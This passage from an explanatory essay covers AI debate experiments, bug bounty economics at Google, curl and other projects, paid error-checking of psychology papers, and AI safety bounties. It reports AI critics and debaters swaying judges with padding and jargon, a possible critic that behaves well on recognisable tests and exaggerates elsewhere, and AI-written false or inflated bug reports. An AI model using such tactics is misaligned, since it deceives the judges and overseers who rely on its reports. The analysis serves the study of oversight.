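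Carro and colleagues likewise found no reliable benefit from expanding AI panels from three judges to seven. Making three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reach agreement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed several models. Those judges also had different invented personalities, so it's unclear which kind of variety mattered. Agreement among copies of one model is weak confirmation, like agreement among short sellers who know each other, and a critic's argument that fools one copy will probably fool the rest.

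### Rhetorical tricks

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style alone could win votes. AI models debated four detective stories, one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both sides drew on the same facts and could not invent evidence. A model then rewrote one side's later speeches to use one of four tricks: tying everything back to its opening facts, padding, faulty logic or professional-sounding jargon. Each of 369 people read one debate, named the culprit and earned an extra 50 cents if correct.

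When the first speaker used a trick, 66.9% of people sided with that speaker, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used one. Liu and colleagues estimate from this gap that using a trick raised a speaker's support by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a plausible range of about 3 to 14. The estimates for single tricks ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for padding, but none was statistically significant alone. DeepMind's critic also learned to use padding before Kenton and colleagues limited the length of what it wrote.

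There are two reasons to be cautious about the 8.6 points. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using the trick and moved none away, so they selected tricks that were likely to work. Also, 70.8% of people sided with the first speaker in the unaltered debates, slightly more than when that speaker used a trick. The tricks therefore seem to have helped mainly the second speaker, although only 72 people judged the unaltered debates.

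Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and the difference may come from the stories rather than the order. Among people who explained their answers, accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across the stories.

People in the study who could say which side had used a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. They were no better at naming the culprit, perhaps because they also discounted tricks used in support of the truth. People who said they had relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others. Most of that difference came from a story about a stolen necklace, in which marks left by high heels pointed to the thief. In the easiest story, people who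 cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists and asking them to assess the evidence before they vote, but the study did not test any remedy.

AI judges have a related weakness in detecting exaggeration. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) edited texts and checked whether seven AI judges changed their verdicts when they should. The judges often noticed when an edit made a claim broader, but largely missed edits that made a claim more certain. A critic could exploit this by changing "the accounts may be wrong" to "the accounts are wrong".

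### Why the results differ

The two October studies found different relationships between confidence and accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' debates, people who were at least 85% confident afterwards were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. In Liu and colleagues' debates, the most confident people were right less than half the time, and more confident people were somewhat more likely to side with the speaker using a trick. The stories contained misleading clues, which may have made people confident in the wrong suspect. Giving confident judges more votes could therefore improve verdicts on plain factual questions but worsen them when a critic is good at sounding convincing.

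Judges also had different ways to check what they read across the studies. A judge can work through a program line by line, but Carro and colleagues told people not to look anything up, and Liu and colleagues' participants never saw the original story. In the unaltered detective debates, people were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Liu and colleagues did not ask for a verdict before the debate or test consultancy, so their results show that tricks can sway judges but not whether debate helped them.

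Differences in what the judges already knew explain some of the remaining conflict. Khan and colleagues' judges lacked the text and Carro and colleagues' human judges lacked the facts, so both could learn from the debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 already knew most of the facts, and the gpt-oss judge was already as good as its critic. The rules may matter too. In both October studies, one debater always had to defend a falsehood, while Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree. Nobody has yet changed the task, the judge and the rules one at a time, so how much each contributes isn't known.

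Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic before relying on it. A designer would take a small set of problems with known answers, measure whether the critic beats the judge working alone, and read the verdicts to see whether the judge checks objections. The designer would have to repeat the test if the critic is still in training, because the critic may learn which objections the judge doesn't check.

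## Bug bounties and paid red-teaming in practice

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in an organisation's software. The organisation's staff usually judge the reports. They can often test a claim by running the software, so they are harder to fool than shareholders or a weak AI judge. However, every false report takes some of their time.

### What higher rewards bought at Google

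In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty programme, which it had barely changed since 2013. The top reward for a flaw in its most sensitive systems rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive ones stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, covering 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 people. Two other Google programmes that had kept their rewards the same served as a comparison.

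Google received about 13 more vulnerabilities a month after it raised its rewards, an increase of 37%. The higher rewards may not have caused all of the increase. Wang and colleagues' plausible range for the jump in July 2024 ran from a fall of 8 a month to a rise of 28. The evidence is stronger for the most valuable flaws. Google received three more a month in its most sensitive systems, and the estimated jump in July was statistically significant. The comparison programmes had no significant change in any type of flaw.

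The table shows two other groups of valuable reports, which overlap.

| Type of report | Per month, before | Per month, after | Average payment, before | Average payment, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 |
| Exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 |

On these figures, Google's monthly spending on high-severity flaws rose from about $23,000 to $116,000. Even if the higher rewards brought in all the additional reports, each one cost about $17,000, because Google also paid more for the reports it would have received anyway. That may still be cheap compared with the damage from an attack.

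The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them was unusually productive. People already in the programme also turned to more valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals respond to higher pay, while people who find a bug by accident report it as long as the reward makes up for the effort of reporting. Some of the productive newcomers may have left other companies' programmes, in which case those programmes lost part of what Google gained.

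The study counts only vulnerabilities that Google's reviewers accepted. Most reports never lead to a confirmed bug, and the study doesn't show whether higher rewards attracted more unconfirmed reports too. Its data end in 2024, before AI tools made it easy to write a convincing report about a bug that didn't exist.

### The flood at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and a small team maintains it. In 2025 its bounty attracted a growing number of AI-written reports, many of them false. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, tried several defences, according to LWN. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

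The project also moved its reports from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub, a site for sharing code. That proved to be a mistake, and *curl security moves again* (2026) announced a return to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards. In April Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk reports were no longer a problem. About 15% to 16% of reports now described real vulnerabilities, equal to or slightly above the share in 2024, before the flood of junk reports. More of the remaining reports described ordinary bugs.

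Ending the rewards probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which is hard to explain if most people had been reporting for the money. AI tools also improved at the same time. In an informal poll, developers of many other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, including developers of Firefox, whose maker, Mozilla, runs its own bounty.

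There is some evidence that rewards make reports worse. People who found flaws in the Apache Software Foundation's software could report them directly for no pay, or through the platform huntr.com for a possible reward. In *huntr.com discontinued*, Apache writes that most reports it receives now involve AI, but that those from huntr.com seemed especially sloppy. Apache stopped accepting them. It gave no counts, and the two routes may attract different people, so this is only weak evidence that the reward was to blame.

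### Real bugs with inflated severity

By late 2026, false reports to curl were "practically gone", but the maintainers could hardly keep up with the accurate ones, according to Stenberg's later posts, including *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The project refused all vulnerability reports in July to give the maintainers a rest. From October 26, it told people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where others could help assess them.

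Some people worried that a reporter might mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and publish it. Stenberg considered this unlikely because it was "basically unheard of" for anybody to understate a problem. Honest reporters should sometimes underestimate severity, so this suggests a bias towards exaggeration even without a cash reward. But people who underrate a flaw may never report it as a vulnerability, and curl would then see only the overestimates.

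In November Anthropic's OSS Scanner, an AI service that searches open-source code for flaws, sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it claimed to remove.

The scanner's precision was therefore 11% counting only vulnerabilities, but 91% counting all real bugs. curl's maintainers had also tightened their criteria for low-severity vulnerabilities, so more of the same findings might have counted a year earlier. Anyone who pays critics by their precision has to define a flaw first and keep that definition fixed while comparing them.

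Precision also doesn't measure how serious each confirmed finding is. In September an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had reported one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. An attack would have been very difficult, but the maintainers still moved their next release up by two weeks. That report may have been worth more than the 45 later ones combined.

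### Deposits and demonstrations

Bounty platforms have had the same surge. Lee (2026), a HackerOne vice-president, reports in *Navigating the AI Wave* that HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. AI agents now process nearly half of all reports, closing clear cases of spam, duplicates and reports that don't describe a vulnerability. Lee says the agents are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simpler cases. A person reviews any automatic closure that a researcher comments on.

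That half can include accurate reports, because a duplicate can describe a real flaw. Several people may run similar AI tools on the same public code and find the same bug. If a programme pays only the first of them, the others' accurate work goes unpaid.

Cohen argues in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* that AI has made bug reports very easy to produce, while companies still have to pay engineers to check them. When finding and writing up a possible flaw took a lot of work, few people submitted one with a 1% chance of being right. Cohen suggests a deposit of about $100, with refunds for people who were wrong but sincere.

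How well a deposit deters weak reports depends on the reward. Suppose a report has a 1% chance of earning $5,000. Submitting it gains $50 on average if there is no deposit, but loses $49 if rejection means forfeiting a $100 deposit. If the reward were $50,000, submitting the same report with that deposit would gain about $400 on average. A company that raises its rewards may therefore need to raise its deposits too.

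Cantina, a bounty platform, already lets programmes require deposits from researchers. Under its *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* rules, researchers get the money back if a finding is valid or if they made an honest mistake, but lose it for spam or for inflating a flaw's severity. The penalty for inflating severity covers exaggerated reports of real flaws, which schemes that penalise only rejected claims can miss.

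Under Cantina's rules, AI-generated submissions also forfeit the deposit. Taken literally, that rule would punish people for using AI to write a report, even if the flaw is real. At curl, nearly all of the good reports now involve AI.

A bounty program that keeps the fees from rejected reports has a reason to reject them. Cohen warns that scammers could set up bounties for fake projects, collect the fees and refuse to pay rewards. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, avoids this by making people "burn" (permanently destroy) a small amount of cryptocurrency to submit a report. The foundation gains nothing from a rejection, but nobody gets a refund, so an honest report costs as much to submit as a false one.

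The foundation also discards any report that lacks a reproducible demonstration of the flaw. For most of its software, the demonstration must work on a small test network or in a standard test, and it can't start from conditions that could never occur. The judge can then run the demonstration instead of weighing an argument.

Requiring people to demonstrate a bug doesn't always keep the number of reports manageable. Turso's *The Wonders of AI* describes a bounty for bugs in the company's database. To claim it, people had to extend Turso's testing software until it exposed the bug. Bad submissions were rare while this took skill, but Turso retired the bounty after AI tools brought in more submissions than it could handle.

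### Track records and new accounts

Programmes can also turn away people whose earlier reports were poor. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, uses HackerOne's "signal", a score based on the quality of a researcher's past reports. Node.js' *HackerOne signal requirement* sets the minimum at 1.0. People below it can still contact the security team through a chat channel, so a serious warning from somebody with a bad record can get through.

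New researchers don't need a score. This is fairer to honest beginners than treating them worse until they build a reputation, which Friedman and Resnick recommend when people can easily change pseudonyms. But it also lets someone with a poor record start again under another name. HackerOne has since partly closed this gap by verifying people's identities before they can submit to a bounty, which gives each person something close to the single lasting identifier that Friedman and Resnick proposed.

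A minimum score also allows some false reports from people with good records. According to one reader of Cohen's post, researchers on Sherlock, another platform, are eligible for payment only if they have at least two valid findings and more than 20% of their submissions are valid. Somebody with five valid findings could submit 19 invalid ones and still qualify.

### Planting bugs to keep people searching

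Bounties can also fail when software has few bugs, because people stop searching if they expect to find nothing. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes planting a bug and offering a prize for finding it too.

Suppose a program has a 50% chance of containing a serious bug, and a researcher who searches has a 20% chance of finding it if it exists. The search costs the researcher $300 in time. On average, one search in ten succeeds, so the prize has to be at least $3,000 to make searching worthwhile. The company could instead plant a bug that every searcher will find and offer $300 for it. It pays an average of $300 per search either way, but with the planted bug it never needs to have more than $300 available.

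A planted bug therefore helps a company whose budget is too small to attract as many searchers as it wants. Gersbach and colleagues prove that this is more likely when the company highly values finding real bugs or when real bugs are likely to exist. They also prove that one planted bug is enough. Planted bugs serve only to attract searchers, so the company should put all the money for them on whichever one is easiest to find.

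In the model, searching is a single decision, and anyone who searches has the same chance of finding the real bug, whether or not they find the planted one. In practice, somebody who found an easy planted bug in ten minutes could collect the $300 and stop. The company could hide the planted bug where only a thorough search would find it, but then fewer people would expect to win the prize. The company would also have to keep some reward for real bugs, or people would have little reason to report them.

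### Measuring honesty with planted flaws

Gersbach and colleagues designed planted flaws to motivate people, but the flaws could also help measure a critic's honesty. By themselves they measure only recall, so a critic could find nine of ten planted flaws and still invent 50 others. Estimating how often the critic raises false alarms also requires work known to be sound, such as short programs that software has proved correct.

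The test needs many such items. A critic that invents a flaw in 10% of sound programs has a 35% chance of raising no false alarms on ten sound programs, and a 4% chance on 30. One planted bug may be enough to motivate people, but it isn't enough to measure their accuracy.

Even a large test can't directly separate lies from mistakes, because an honest critic also raises false alarms. Planting flaws of known severity would give better evidence. A critic making honest errors should rate some flaws too high and others too low. A critic that overrates nine out of ten is biased, whatever the reason, and the judge can discount its ratings. Such a test would have been useful at curl, where nobody knew a flaw's true severity until the maintainers had assessed it.

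The critic must not be able to recognise a test that uses planted flaws, because a dishonest critic could behave well on anything that looked planted and exaggerate elsewhere. An employee who knows where the flaws are planted could also sell that information. The test doesn't show whether a critic who fails to report a flaw missed it or kept quiet, perhaps to sell it to an attacker for more than the bounty.

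### Paying people to check published research

The ERROR project applies the bug bounty model to science by paying reviewers to look for mistakes in influential psychology papers, including errors in code, statistics and citations. The University of Bern's *ERROR* lists a budget of 250,000 Swiss francs for February 2024 to January 2028, and the team planned to review 100 papers in that time.

Unlike an ordinary bounty, the fees described in Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* go to reviewers even when they find nothing.

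| Result of the review | Reviewer receives | Authors receive |
|---|---|---|
| No errors or only minor ones | Up to 1,000 francs, plus a bonus for any errors | 500 francs |
| Major errors | Up to 1,000 francs, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs | 250 francs |

The basic fee pays reviewers for a careful check even if they find no errors. This avoids the problem in Bova and colleagues' model, in which bounties gave inspectors no reason to be thorough once companies behaved well. Reviewers can still earn much more by making an error look serious, but ERROR's staff decide how severe each error is.

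The staff are more independent than a company judging flaws in its own product, but they have a budget to protect, which may tempt them to understate how serious errors are. If all 100 reviews earned the largest bonus, the fees would reach 375,000 francs. The staff may also be tempted to overstate errors, since a project that finds few serious ones could struggle to attract more funding.

ERROR asks authors for permission because it needs their data and code. By August 2024 it had permission for only 17 of the 134 papers it had selected. Few of the other authors replied, and some had lost the data or couldn't share it for legal reasons. Authors who doubt their own results have the most reason to refuse, and an extra 250 francs is unlikely to persuade them. The reviewed papers could therefore contain fewer serious errors than the literature as a whole.

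Suitable reviewers are also scarce. Many people with the right skills are doctoral students or recent graduates, who could harm their careers by criticising senior researchers. A bonus of 2,500 francs may not make up for that risk.

In mid-2024 ERROR had completed one review and had 12 more under way, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. The neuroscientist Russ Poldrack had checked a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel and found only minor errors. Wessel then ran a simulation and estimated a 96% chance that at least one error remained in the data. So a paper may still contain errors even after a careful paid review finds no major ones.

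### Bounties for AI safety

AI companies now offer bounties for flaws in how their models behave as well as in their software. Behavioral flaws are harder to confirm because a model can respond differently to the same request. To account for this, OpenAI requires some attacks to work at least half the time.

If the judge tries an attack ten times and requires five successes, the judge will reject an attack with a true success rate of 50% about 38% of the time, and accept one with a true rate of only 40% about 37% of the time. More attempts would reduce both kinds of error but take up more of the judge's time.

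The companies differ in what they pay for and how they organise it. OpenAI pays for universal jailbreaks through its biology programme and for other harms through its Safety Bug Bounty. Google used to handle AI reports within its programme for abuse of its services. In 2025 it opened a separate AI programme with clearer rules on scope and rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, and added AI features to its Chrome bounty. The Gray Swan contest, sponsored by several AI companies, has a fixed prize fund, which limits the cost however many flaws people find.

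A company that runs its own bounty decides which harms are eligible, judges the findings and pays for them. Google's published reward tables give only maximum amounts, and its reviewers can pay less if, for example, an attack works only under limited conditions. A company can save money and avoid embarrassment by rejecting a valid report. Good researchers may go elsewhere if it often does this, but they can find out only if others are free to discuss their rejected reports. Confidentiality agreements like the one in OpenAI's biology programme can keep dangerous methods secret, but they can also hide unfair decisions.

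A company may also define harm too narrowly. Suppose it pays only for ways around its biological safeguards, and a researcher discovers that the model gives unsafe drug doses when people ask in Swahili. The finding could matter more than another jailbreak, but it would earn nothing. A bounty for defeating a company's safety test also doesn't reward anyone for showing that the test leaves out an important danger.

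Opening a bounty to every possible harm would make reports harder to judge and could bring in too many of them, as happened to curl. A company could instead pay a few outsiders a fixed fee to look for harms its bounty doesn't cover, as ERROR does for papers. These outsiders would have less reason to exaggerate than people paid only when the company accepts a finding, though they might hold back criticism if they hoped to be hired again.
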